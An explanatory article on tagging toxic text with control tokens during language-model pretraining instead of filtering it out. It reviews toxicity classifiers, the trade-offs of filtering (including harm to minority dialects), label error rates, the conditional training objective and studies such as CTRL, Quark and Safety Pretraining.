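# Tagging toxic text during pretraining instead of removing it

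## Why toxic text is removed, and what tagging does instead

Developers usually search a language model's training text for insults, slurs and threats, and delete what they find. Toxicity tagging instead keeps the abusive passages and labels each one, so that the model learns from the abuse and its label together. If the method works, the model can recognise and discuss abuse but writes it only when someone supplies the label.

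A language model learns most of what it knows during pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training. The developer trains the model on a very large corpus, drawn mainly from the web, to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. The resulting base model continues any text in the manner of the corpus. The training objective rewards predicting the next word of a racist rant as much as predicting the next word of a recipe, so the model also learns to imitate the abuse found on web pages. Instruction and safety training then start from this model. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes this as still the situation for current models.

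Only a small share of web text is abusive, but the web is so large that this still amounts to a lot of text. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan et al., 2020) scored the roughly eight million documents that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, was trained on, and classed 4.3% of them as toxic. At least 40,000 of the documents had been shared on r/The_Donald, a forum that Reddit had quarantined, and 4,000 on r/WhiteRights, which it had banned. When GPT-2 wrote without a prompt, the most toxic sample in a batch of 100 scored 0.65 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

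### Toxicity scores and filters

That scale comes from the Perspective API, a scoring service run by Google's Jigsaw unit. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. It trained the classifier on online comments labeled by human raters. The score estimates the probability that a text is toxic, so a text scored 0.7 is not necessarily nastier than one scored 0.5. Unitary trained its open-source classifier, Detoxify, on comment collections that Jigsaw published, so it uses much the same notion of toxicity. Detoxify also gives separate scores for threats, insults, obscenity and attacks on identity. Both classifiers make mistakes, often on text that merely mentions a minority group.

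To filter toxic text, the developer picks a threshold, scores every document and deletes those above the threshold before training begins. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) notes that Perspective's documentation suggests thresholds anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9. Filtering practice also varies. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) reviews 55 technical reports and finds toxicity classifiers in the pipelines of Qwen, Gemma and OLMo, and a list of forbidden words in that of T5. The reports on GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, among others, mention no such filter.

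### Measuring what a model writes

Gehman and colleagues also built the test that much of the later work relies on. They took 100,000 sentences from an open copy of GPT-2's corpus, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts score 0.5 or more and count as toxic, and about 77,000 count as non-toxic. The model being tested writes 25 continuations of each prompt, up to 20 tokens long, and Perspective scores them all.

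Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores for a prompt, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or higher. If the most toxic continuations of three prompts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, expected maximum toxicity is 0.6 and toxicity probability is two thirds. GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48 on the non-toxic prompts, compared with 0.75 and 0.88 on the toxic ones.

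Both measures depend on the worst of 25 continuations, so they are much higher than the rate at which a reader would encounter abuse. If each continuation had an independent 3% chance of being toxic, 53% of prompts would produce at least one toxic continuation, giving a toxicity probability of 0.53. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) points out that 20 tokens can be too few to judge, and that cutting a continuation off in the middle of a word can leave a swear word at the end. Jigsaw may also change the classifier over time, so scores from different years may not be exactly comparable.

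All of this concerns abusive language, so polite instructions for making a poison would score close to zero for toxicity. For models that follow instructions, researchers therefore also report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils.

### What filtering achieves and what it costs

Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, a cleaned web crawl, then trained the same architecture from scratch on three filtered versions of C4. Toxicity thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. On non-toxic prompts, toxicity probability fell from 0.44 for the unfiltered model to 0.28, 0.20 and 0.17 for the filtered ones. On toxic prompts, it fell from 0.87 to 0.63, 0.56 and 0.41. Human raters also rated the filtered models' output less toxic.

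Filtering works, but the amount of text lost grows quickly as the threshold drops. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.05 removed another 131 million documents and reduced the figure for non-toxic prompts from 0.20 to 0.17. Only 0.6% of C4 scores 0.5 or higher, so nearly everything these filters deleted was text the classifier had rated as probably harmless.

Filtering raised the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The model trained with the strictest filter predicted about as poorly as a model with 417 million parameters, less than a third of its size, trained on unfiltered text. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, dropped from 50.1% to 34.9%. Loss rose by 7% on the least toxic documents and by 34% on those with toxicity scores of 0.5 or more. The researchers saw no sign of overfitting, so repetition of the smaller corpus does not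 seem to explain the damage. The filtered models still wrote sentences about as grammatical and comprehensible as before.

Filtering worsened the model's predictions most on text about and by minorities. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors equally well, but after filtering, loss rose more on the sentences about women. Among ethnic groups, loss rose most on sentences about Hispanic Americans. It also rose more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in White-aligned English, although the unfiltered model was already much worse at predicting the African-American English tweets.

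Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, trace this pattern to the human ratings behind the classifiers. Raters who do not know African-American English mark it as toxic too often, and a good deal of real abuse is aimed at minorities. In the rated comments, the toxic label therefore correlates with the dialect and with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". They tested four ways of making the output of a finished model, GPT-2 medium, less toxic, and did not alter its pretraining data. One method, which steers the model's internal states away from toxicity, multiplied perplexity (another measure of poor prediction) by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mention a minority. The same cause applies to data filters, which rely on the same kind of ratings, but the size of the effect there cannot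 be judged from these figures.

The extent of this harm depends on the filter. In a web sample, Stranisci and Hardmeier found that Perspective at a threshold of 0.8 removed nearly equal shares of the mentions of Western women (0.13%) and Western men (0.11%). The classifier used to filter Dolma, the corpus of the OLMo models, removed 0.9% and 0.3%. In a later audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) asked two annotators about sentences that filters had flagged. The annotators would have kept 88.5% of them, though the sample was deliberately weighted towards disputed cases.

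A model that has read less abuse may also be worse at recognising it, which matters if someone wants to use the model for moderation. This drawback was the main reason tagging became attractive. Longpre and colleagues measured the effect in models with 1.5 billion parameters. They filtered C4 at several thresholds, trained a model on each version, and then fine-tuned each model on datasets of hateful and offensive language to test how well it could tell toxic text from harmless text. They also ran an inverse filter, which deletes the *least* toxic documents. The table shows the percentage change in performance relative to a model trained on all of C4.

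| Documents deleted | Share of C4 kept | Toxic generation | Toxicity identification | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.9 | 94.9% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Score above 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Score above 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Score above 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |
| Score below 0.06 (inverse) | 92.2% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |

Toxic generation falls much faster than identification, so on these numbers the trade-off is reasonable for a developer who cares only about clean output. Exposure to toxic text seems to matter most for identifying the hard cases. At a threshold of 0.3, most of the drop in identification comes from DynaHate, a collection of adversarial examples of hate speech. The models' score fell from 84.2 to 75.6 on DynaHate's fourth round, but only from 91.2 to 89.4 on Social Bias Frames, a dataset of offensive and stereotyping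 posts.

The inverse filter also shrank the corpus, yet toxicity identification and question answering both improved, so it is hard to attribute the losses in the other rows to missing data alone. Each row comes from a single training run, so differences of a percent or so may be noise. Longpre and colleagues concluded that developers should prioritise toxicity identification during pretraining and reduce toxic output by other means afterwards.

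### The proposal

Tagging is an attempt to escape this trade by curbing the output within pretraining itself. Take a short post in which one sentence out of three is abusive:

| Treatment | What the model reads in training |
|---|---|
| Filtering | Nothing: the post scores above the threshold and never enters the corpus. |
| Standard pretraining | The Mill Street bridge reopens on Monday after nine months of repairs. Whoever planned this is a brainless idiot. Take the ferry until then. |
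| Tagging | TOXIC The Mill Street bridge reopens on Monday after nine months of repairs. Whoever planned this is a brainless idiot. Take the ferry until then. |

The filter discards the news about the bridge and the ferry along with the insult. Tagging keeps all three sentences and labels the kind of text the model is about to predict. Here the tag is an ordinary word in front of the whole post, but a developer could also use a special vocabulary item or mark only the middle sentence. When the model later writes for a user, the developer leaves out the toxic tag or supplies a tag for clean text.

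Tagging repairs only part of the harm to minority dialects. If the classifier wrongly flags a harmless tweet in African-American English, the tweet stays in the corpus and the model can learn from it. But the model also learns to associate such tweets with the toxic tag, so steering it with the clean tag moves its output away from the dialect. Xu and colleagues expected this problem in any model that generates text from labels.

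The proposal depends on two separate claims, and evidence for one does not support the other. The first is that toxic text teaches a model something useful. Testing this means comparing a model that has read the text with one that has not, ideally using corpora of equal size. Results from the inverse filter support the claim, but *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) gives a reason to doubt it. Removing the 3.39% of sentences that were toxic or hateful from a small corpus hurt performance slightly, but removing the same number of harmless sentences hurt it just as much.

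Scale may further weaken the case for keeping toxic text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that models trained without a given domain were only marginally worse at recognising text from it, and that the gap closed as the models grew. If the same holds for abuse, the drop that Longpre and colleagues measured at 1.5 billion parameters would overstate the loss in a current model. However, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that large models with enough training do best on an unfiltered crawl and even benefit from text that looks low-quality. That paper studies quality rather than toxicity, so it supports keeping toxic text only indirectly.

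The other claim is that the tag keeps ordinary output clean. Testing this requires measuring the toxicity of the model's output without the clean tag as well as with it, since most users will never supply a tag. The earliest results were discouraging. Gehman and colleagues continued GPT-2's pretraining on about 150,000 documents, with a toxic or non-toxic token in front of a random sample of them, and then put the non-toxic token before each test prompt. Toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell from 0.48 to 0.44, while continued pretraining on non-toxic documents alone lowered it to 0.23. The experiment was a weak test of tagging during pretraining, because GPT-2 had already been trained on its whole original corpus without tags.

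CTRL, a 2019 model trained with tags from the start, gives a slightly better idea of what tagging does. Its tags name the source of a text. Given only its Wikipedia tag, CTRL wrote markedly less abuse than when given only its web links tag. When Gehman and colleagues added non-toxic prompts from the web, most of this difference disappeared, with a toxicity probability of 0.44 under the Wikipedia tag and 0.50 under the web links tag. The prompt largely overrode the tag, though CTRL was not trained with a tag for toxicity itself.

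## Scoring the text and deciding what gets a tag

A pretraining corpus is too large to label by hand, so a classifier has to do it. The developer chooses the classifier, how to divide the text for scoring, and which scores get a tag. Three papers made these choices quite differently. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) scored one sentence at a time with Detoxify. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2023) used Perspective to score chunks of 2,000 tokens. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) rated web text for harm in general, on a scale from 0 to 5.

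| | Detoxify on sentences | Perspective on chunks | 0-to-5 harm scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer | One classifier | One classifier | An embedding classifier and a language model, whichever scores higher |
| Toxic or harm tag | Sentences scoring above 0.00056 | 90% of the chunks scoring 0.5 or more | Passages rated unsafe |
| Clean tag | All other sentences | 50% or 90% of the chunks scoring below 0.1 | None |
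| No tag | 1% of sentences, at random | All other chunks | All other text |

### The scorer

Detoxify and Perspective estimate how likely readers are to find a text abusive. Maini and colleagues wrote a longer rubric to catch subtler harm as well. Mild swearing scores 1. Minor insults score 2, as does mild medical or financial advice without a disclaimer. Stereotypes about a group, non-graphic sexual content and moderate violence score 3. Slurs and extremist beliefs score 4, and violent threats or instructions for illegal acts score 5. A text gets the highest score that applies. A harm tag based on this scale therefore covers a much more varied set of texts than a toxicity tag does.

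The group had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rate web pages with this rubric and treated its ratings as the correct answers. They trained an embedding classifier to reproduce those ratings. The classifier turns a text into a list of numbers and uses them to pick a score. Most web pages score 0, so the group added 9,000 examples from 4chan and two collections of toxic text, and weighted mistakes on unsafe examples more heavily in training. The second scorer is Qwen 2.5-7B, a general-purpose language model that they prompted with the rubric.

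Taking the higher of the two scores catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text. Suppose each scorer catches 70% of harmful passages and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent. Together they would catch 91% and wrongly flag about 4%. The real gain is probably smaller, because both scorers apply the same rubric and will often make the same mistakes. Maini and colleagues accepted the extra false alarms because they also used the scores to select safe training text and wanted to keep harmful passages out of it.

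Some language models are unsuitable for this job because they give harmless text toxicity scores that are far too high. Among the rejected candidates, Llama 3.1-8B gave a student's post about motorised sunglasses a 4, citing self-harm and radiation exposure. Qwen 2.5-1.5B gave a page of Christmas worksheets a 3 for "illegal activity".

### The segment

A tag at the top of the post about the Mill Street bridge applies to the news about the ferry as much as to the insult. Tagging only the middle sentence would teach the model more precisely what the tag means. Short segments also suit the classifiers, which were trained on online comments. Korbak and colleagues split their documents into sentences for this reason.

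Prabhumoye and colleagues tested the effect of length by scoring ten documents whole and in pieces. One document of 9,917 characters scored 0.09 as a whole, but its 5,000-character pieces averaged 0.24, which moved it from fifth-lowest to eighth-lowest of the ten. A threshold of 0.2 would therefore have tagged it when scored in pieces but not when scored whole. All five documents longer than 5,000 characters scored higher in pieces, though ten documents is a small sample.

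Whole-document scores can also put tags on the wrong text when a developer cuts long documents to fit the model's context window. The model may read a toxic tag in front of a harmless passage because of an insult in a different window. Prabhumoye and colleagues avoided this by first cutting the text into 2,000-token chunks, then scoring the same chunks the model would read. This left 48 tokens of the window for the label.

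The researchers report that working on chunks reduces toxicity by about 11 percentage points more than working on whole documents, but the experiment behind this figure compared two filters and used no tags. Filtering whole documents lowered toxicity probability by 4.6% relative to an unfiltered model, while filtering chunks lowered it by 16%. Some of this gap may arise because the chunk filter removed more of the corpus (4.14% of chunks, against 2.5% of documents) and because the researchers topped up only the chunk-filtered corpus with clean text.

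More direct evidence comes from Korbak and colleagues, who found that a tag before each segment worked substantially better than one before the whole document. A drawback of scoring each sentence separately is that some sentences are abusive only in context. For example, "They should all be sent back" is abusive after a sentence about immigrants but harmless after one about faulty toasters.

### Thresholds and the share tagged

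Most text gets a low score, so the threshold determines whether a tag covers a small part of the corpus or most of it. Prabhumoye and colleagues scored a 339-billion-token corpus, and 73.6% of chunks fell below 0.2 while only 4.14% were above 0.5. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 would nearly double the toxic share, to 8.07%.

The toxic chunks also cluster in certain sources. They make up 18% of BookCorpus2, a collection of mostly fiction books, but only 0.1% of NIH ExPorter, a set of medical research abstracts. The toxic tag therefore partly marks fiction, so steering a model away from it may also make the model's prose less like fiction.

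Prabhumoye and colleagues classified chunks scoring 0.5 or more as toxic and chunks scoring below 0.1 as clean, and left the 61% in between unlabeled. They also left some of the toxic and clean chunks unlabeled at random, so that the model would see such text both with and without a label. In the version that worked best, 3.73% of all chunks had a toxic label and 31.13% had a clean one.

Labelling more chunks as clean made the model less toxic when it was given the clean label, but did not make its output less toxic when no label was given. With clean labels on 31% of chunks, a 357-million-parameter model had a toxicity probability of 0.15 when given the clean label, compared with 0.23 when only 3.8% of chunks had clean labels. Without a label at generation, the two versions scored 0.33 and 0.32, and a model trained on unlabelled text scored 0.36. The gain from the extra clean labels was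 smaller at 1.3 billion parameters.

Korbak and colleagues used a single, very low threshold of 0.00056, which must refer to Detoxify's estimated probability of toxicity. A sentence that Detoxify gives a 1-in-1,700 chance of being toxic would therefore get the bad tag. Samples from their model trained without tags had an average score of 0.0141. The bad tag presumably covers many sentences that nobody would object to.

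They chose this value by training several models, varying only the threshold, and weighing two measures. These were how toxic each model's samples were and how far its predictions diverged from those of GPT-3, a much larger model used as a benchmark for general ability. A stricter threshold leaves fewer sentences with the good tag, but a very strict definition of clean text was evidently compatible with reasonable ability. The models had only 124 million parameters, and the best threshold may well be different for larger ones.

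They also left 1% of sentences untagged at random. This brought the model slightly closer to GPT-3 at almost no cost in toxicity.

With one threshold or two, the label doesn't show how far past the cutoff a text's toxicity is. Prabhumoye and colleagues tried writing the exact score into the label instead, but this reduced toxicity much less than using two fixed values. Maini and colleagues scatter the tag through a harmful passage instead of placing it once in front. They tried inserting it at 3%, 5% and 10% of positions, and 5% gave the lowest attack success rate.

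### How often the labels are wrong

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) audited one of these classifiers in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They inserted short moral reflections into harmful documents instead of tagging them, but they found those documents with the 0-to-5 harm scale. They scored documents from Dolma 3, a later version of the OLMo corpus, and treated a score of 3 or more as harmful. This flagged 4.7% of the documents, counting duplicates once. They then had Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable Anthropic model, rate samples of the flagged documents again.

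Most of the flags were false alarms. Of the 975 documents the classifier scored 5, Opus confirmed only 2.7% as severe and rated 61% as benign (0 or 1). Typical false alarms were domain registration records, safety data sheets, source code and spam. Opus also lowered the scores of 85% of the documents the classifier scored 3, which puts them below the cutoff for harm. If the samples are representative, at least 62% of all flagged documents were not harmful by Opus's standard, counting only these two groups.

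Minder and colleagues audited only the embedding classifier, in a larger version that Maini and colleagues released. Maini and colleagues themselves combined two scorers, but adding a second scorer and taking the higher score would not remove any of these false alarms. Human raters might also disagree with Opus about what is harmful. The audit sampled only flagged documents, so it doesn't estimate how much harmful text the classifier missed.

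### What the errors do to training

Missed toxic text and false alarms affect the model differently. For example, a developer might have a million segments, 4% of them toxic. The classifier catches 80% of the toxic segments (its recall) and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). The developer tags every flagged segment as toxic and the rest as clean.

| | Tagged toxic | Tagged clean | Total |
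|---|---|---|---|
| Actually toxic | 32,000 | 8,000 | 40,000 |
| Actually harmless | 19,200 | 940,800 | 960,000 |
| Total | 51,200 | 948,800 | 1,000,000 |

Only 62.5% of the segments tagged as toxic really are toxic. The classifier rarely flags harmless text, but there is 24 times as much harmless text as toxic text, so its false alarms pile up. Among the segments tagged as clean, 0.84% are still toxic. For a toxic share *p*, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, the general formula is:

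toxic share of clean-tagged text = *p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

A model that matched its training data perfectly would therefore write toxic segments 0.84% of the time under the clean tag. That is well below 4%, but more training on the same labels would not lower it. Filtering with the same classifier and threshold has the same limit, because it removes the 51,200 flagged segments and leaves the other 948,800 for training, including the same 8,000 toxic ones.

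Prabhumoye and colleagues' filtering experiments show that a model can learn a lot of abuse from text below the threshold. When they replaced every chunk scoring above 0.5 with a cleaner one, the toxicity probability of a 357-million-parameter model fell only from 0.36 to 0.29. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 reduced the probability to 0.23.

Tagging does less damage than filtering when the classifier flags harmless text, as with the tweets in African-American English. In the example, tagging keeps the 19,200 harmless segments that a filter would delete. However, the toxic tag becomes a less reliable marker of toxicity, since more than a third of the segments that carry it are harmless.

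A false alarm does less harm when text is tagged than when it is removed, so a developer who tags can use a stricter threshold than one who filters. Suppose a lower threshold raises recall to 95% and the false-positive rate to 10%. The toxic share of clean-tagged text drops to 0.23%, but the classifier now flags 134,000 segments, of which 96,000 are harmless. A filter would delete them all. Prabhumoye and colleagues reserved the clean label for chunks scoring below 0.1, and a filter with that cutoff would have deleted 65% of their corpus. But the stricter threshold only helps when someone supplies the clean tag, because a model generating text without a tag can draw on all of its training data.

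The toxic text that remains under the clean tag is whatever the classifier fails to recognise, which may well be sarcasm or coded insults. If researchers use the same classifier to score the model's output, they will miss the same kinds of abuse there. Korbak and colleagues used Detoxify both to tag the training text and to score the samples, and Prabhumoye and colleagues used Perspective for both. Prabhumoye and colleagues cite earlier work that found a correlation of 0.97 between Perspective's scores and human ratings. This is reassuring about toxicity overall, but Perspective could still consistently miss one kind of abuse.

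### What scoring costs

Scoring a corpus takes little compute compared with training if the classifier is much smaller than the model. Minder and colleagues scored a pool of about 1.15 trillion tokens in about 579 GPU-hours, skipping duplicates within each file, and trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens from this pool. Training requires roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or 9 × 10²¹ operations for one such model. If each GPU sustains 400 trillion operations per second, training takes about 6,250 GPU-hours. Scoring 500 billion tokens at their rate would take about 250 GPU-hours, or roughly 4% of the compute used to train one model.

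Scoring a token takes about two operations per parameter of the scorer, and training on it takes about six per parameter of the model. The ratio of scoring compute to training compute is therefore roughly the scorer's size divided by three times the model's size. The version of Detoxify that Korbak and colleagues used was about as large as the models they trained, so scoring their corpus would take about a third as much compute as training one model on it. Qwen 2.5-7B is four times the size of the 1.7-billion-parameter models that Maini and colleagues trained, so running it over every training token would take more compute than the training itself. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the same scorer would add only about 3%. The developer can reuse the scores for every model trained on the corpus. Prabhumoye and colleagues point out that filtering also requires scoring the whole corpus, so the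 compute used for scoring is no reason to prefer filtering.

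## How a control token before the text steers generation

Once each segment has a label, the developer can put a control token in front of it, one for clean text and another for toxic text. The model then trains on the same text as before, with the same architecture and almost the same loss, but it reads the token before predicting the segment.

### The conditional objective

In standard pretraining, the model reads a text *x* and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. The loss adds up the negative logarithms of these probabilities, so it is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability:

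standard loss = −Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)

Conditional training adds the control token *c* to what the model has already read:

conditional loss = −Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *c*, *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)

In both cases, the model gets the lowest loss by matching the frequencies in its training data. Suppose the phrase "whoever planned this is a" occurs 1,000 times in the corpus, and an insult follows it 22 times:

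| What the model has read | Occurrences | Followed by an insult | Learned probability of an insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| The phrase alone (standard pretraining) | 1,000 | 22 | 2.2% |
| Clean token, then the phrase | 960 | 2 | 0.21% |
| Toxic token, then the phrase | 40 | 20 | 50% |

Conditional training keeps all 22 insults, but most of them come after the toxic token, so the model rarely produces one after the clean token. The 2.2% is the average of the other two probabilities, weighted by how often each token comes with the phrase.

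The model learns to use the token because it makes the next word easier to predict, not because any part of the loss requires it. In the example, the token cuts the average loss for predicting whether an insult comes next from 0.106 to 0.042. If the token carried no information about the text, it would leave the loss unchanged, and the model would learn to ignore it.

Bayes' rule gives the same result from another direction:

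*p*(*x* | clean) = *p*(*x*) × *p*(clean | *x*) / *p*(clean)

Adding the clean token multiplies the probability the model would otherwise give a text by the chance that such a text is clean, divided by the share of all text that is clean. For the insult, this is 2.2% × (2/22) / 0.96, or 0.21% again. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, describes alignment in general this way, with the base model as the prior and training as an update on evidence about what people want.

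Developers also have to decide whether the model should learn to predict the control tokens. Korbak and colleagues put a token before every sentence and counted these tokens in the loss, so their model learned to predict whether the next sentence would be clean. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put a web address before each document and left it out of the loss, because including it slightly hurt performance in preliminary tests.

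### What clean and toxic text share

A language model uses one set of weights for clean and toxic text, whereas a table of counts keeps them apart. The control token is one more vector at the start of the sequence, which the model can use when it predicts each later word. All 1,000 occurrences of the phrase adjust the same weights, so the model also learns grammar, facts and what an insult is from the toxic ones. If the only post that gives the reopening date of the Mill Street bridge is a rant, the model can learn the date from it and later state it politely after the clean token.

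Tagging can do better than filtering only if this sharing carries something useful from toxic text to clean text. A filter that deleted the 40 toxic occurrences would leave 960 occurrences and two insults, and the model would learn the same 0.21%. With unlimited data and perfect learning, a filtered model and a tagged model given the clean token would write the same text.

The sharing can also go wrong. The model might recall the reopening date only after the toxic token, or the insults might leak into its clean output and push the rate above 0.21%. The loss penalises such leaks, but the model has little data to learn the difference from when a phrase occurs only a few times.

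Gao and colleagues provide some evidence that tags and sharing are compatible. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model, trained with web addresses for the first 90% of pretraining, matched the average benchmark score of a standard model trained on 50% more text. After replacing the addresses with meaningless strings, they concluded that tags mainly group documents from the same source, so a tag evidently doesn't need to be meaningful to help. However, they trained each model only once, and their tags named thousands of websites instead of splitting the corpus into clean and toxic text.

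*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found a drawback in experiments with artificial grammars. Putting metadata before the training text improved performance on tasks with long prompts but not on those with short ones. When a tag identifies the kind of text, the model gets less practice at inferring it from the text itself, and a short prompt contains little evidence to infer it from.

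A model that has learned the two distributions can also use Bayes' rule to recognise toxic text. If an insult follows the phrase, the probability that the segment is toxic is 20/22, or 91%. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) used this calculation in *CTRL* to guess which source a sentence came from. Their model matched "My landlord is suing me for unpaid rent." most closely to Reddit's legal advice forum.

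CTRL gave every source the same prior probability, because the actual shares of the corpus favoured the large sources too heavily. For toxicity, equal priors would cause false alarms. When no insult follows the phrase, the segment has a 2% chance of being toxic with the true shares, but a 33% chance if clean and toxic text are assumed to be equally common. The method is also fragile. Removing the full stop from "Global warming is a lie." moved a conspiracy forum out of the top three sources.

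### From source codes to toxicity tokens

Keskar and colleagues at Salesforce trained CTRL, a language model with 1.63 billion parameters, on 140 gigabytes of text. They cut the text into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens and started each one with a code for its source, such as Wikipedia, Books or Reviews. The code Horror marked text from a Reddit forum for scary stories. Because the codes were based on the source, the researchers didn't need a classifier to label the text.

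CTRL continues the same opening words differently depending on the code before them. Given the code Horror and the words "A knife", it generated text about a blade coming through a hole and a woman screaming. With the code Reviews, it generated a four-star review of a knife that does its job well. Other codes set a task, such as translation or answering questions.

Keskar and colleagues could also add a second code to make the text more specific. For reviews, this code could be a rating from 1 to 5. Given a rating of 1, CTRL wrote a complaint about a flimsy phone case. These ratings are the closest thing in CTRL to a toxicity tag, because they grade the text.

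For general web pages, CTRL's control code was the page's address. Even made-up addresses worked. When the researchers changed the year in an invented news link about a US president meeting a British prime minister, the president in the generated article changed from Bush to Obama to Trump. The model had learned how the parts of an address relate to the text, so it could use those parts in new combinations.

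Keskar and colleagues point out that CTRL learns only which words go with which source, not whether those associations are good or bad. The same applies to a toxicity token. It marks a kind of text, and the developer has to choose which kind the model should generate.

A token that names a source also steers the model toward the source's other typical traits. Gao and colleagues found that putting Wikipedia's address before the output made toxic text several times less likely than in a standard model with no address. The choice of address also affected accuracy. Their model correctly answered 60.9% of a set of common-sense questions after a trivia site's address, 54.7% with no address, and 53.6% after the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. A label based on toxicity scores targets abuse more directly, but it can also become associated with traits such as dialect or genre.

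### Adding toxicity tokens to a finished model

Gehman and colleagues applied CTRL's method to toxicity by continuing GPT-2's pretraining on about 150,000 documents tagged with toxic or non-toxic tokens. They trained on these documents three times. They also trained other copies of GPT-2 without tokens on similar numbers of documents, using only very clean or only very toxic text. The table shows each model's toxicity probability when the tagged model is given the non-toxic token.

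| Continued pretraining | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Random documents with tokens | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Non-toxic documents only | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| Toxic documents only | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.96 |

The control tokens helped only slightly, and they didn't preserve the model's general ability. Perplexity on ordinary web text rose from 18.0 to 18.9, compared with 18.6 for the model trained on non-toxic documents.

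The short length of the phase cannot alone explain the weak result, because 150,000 documents are enough to change GPT-2 a great deal. Training on that amount of toxic text raised its toxicity probability without a prompt from 0.33 to 0.93.

The choice of documents probably matters more. The non-toxic documents were the cleanest 2% of the corpus, with an average toxicity score of 0.02, while the tagged documents were a random sample. Only 2.1% of the corpus scored 0.5 or more. With a cutoff of 0.5, about 3,000 of the tagged documents would have had the toxic token, and the rest would have had the non-toxic token. The experiment therefore varied how clean the text was as well as the training method.

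Labelling whole documents weakens the token's effect further. Suppose 30 of the 40 toxic segments in the earlier example are in long documents that score below 0.5 overall, and an insult follows the phrase in 15 of those 30 segments. The non-toxic token now covers 990 occurrences of the phrase, 17 of them followed by an insult, so it lowers the probability of an insult only from 2.2% to 1.7%. Gehman and colleagues found an effect of roughly this size.

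A model may also need time to adjust to new tokens. Korbak and colleagues added theirs to a partly trained model, and both toxicity and general ability got worse over the next 100 million tokens of training. Gehman and colleagues' documents probably came to about 500 million tokens over the three passes, so their model had time to recover. But each document had only one control token, so the model had far fewer chances to learn what the token meant.

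Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, showed that tokens added late can work very well. Quark starts from a finished model, in this case a larger version of GPT-2, and repeats a cycle:

1. The model writes continuations of a set of prompts, and Perspective scores them.
2. The developer sorts all the continuations collected so far by score and divides them into five equal groups, each with its own token.
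3. The model trains on the continuations with their tokens, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.
4. The model writes new continuations after the token for the cleanest group, and the cycle starts again.

On non-toxic prompts, Quark cut toxicity probability from 0.520 to 0.035, while continued pretraining on non-toxic text lowered it only to 0.360. On story prompts, which were not used in its training, Quark cut the probability from 0.610 to 0.018. Its text stayed almost as fluent as GPT-2's.

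Quark's best token marks the cleanest fifth of the samples, whereas Gehman and colleagues' non-toxic token marked nearly the whole corpus. That fifth also gets cleaner with every cycle. A token fixed during pretraining cannot improve this way because it always refers to the same text.

The gain looks smaller in human ratings. Perspective scored Quark's text in both training and evaluation, so Lu and colleagues also asked people to compare pairs of continuations. They rated Quark's less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of pairs and more toxic in 7%. When Quark was compared with the model trained on non-toxic text, each model's continuation was rated less toxic in 12% of pairs. Most single continuations are harmless, so these comparisons reveal little about the most toxic of 25, but the tie is a reason for caution about the tenfold gap in Perspective's figures.

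Quark trains on the model's own output and adds control tokens only after pretraining, so it cannot show whether a model learns anything useful from tagged toxic text. It does show that control tokens can be effective even when they are added late. Korbak and colleagues still got much better results by using them from the start of pretraining.

### The parallel in reinforcement learning

The papers by Lu and colleagues and by Korbak and colleagues both cite an idea from reinforcement learning, which trains a system to choose actions that earn a high reward. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a model on records of games and simulated tasks. The model predicts each action from the situation, the earlier actions and the total reward still to come, known as the return. The user gets good play by asking for a high return. The model can learn from bad games as well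 as good ones because each is labeled with its return. Decision Transformer matched or beat the best comparable methods on Atari games and other standard tests.

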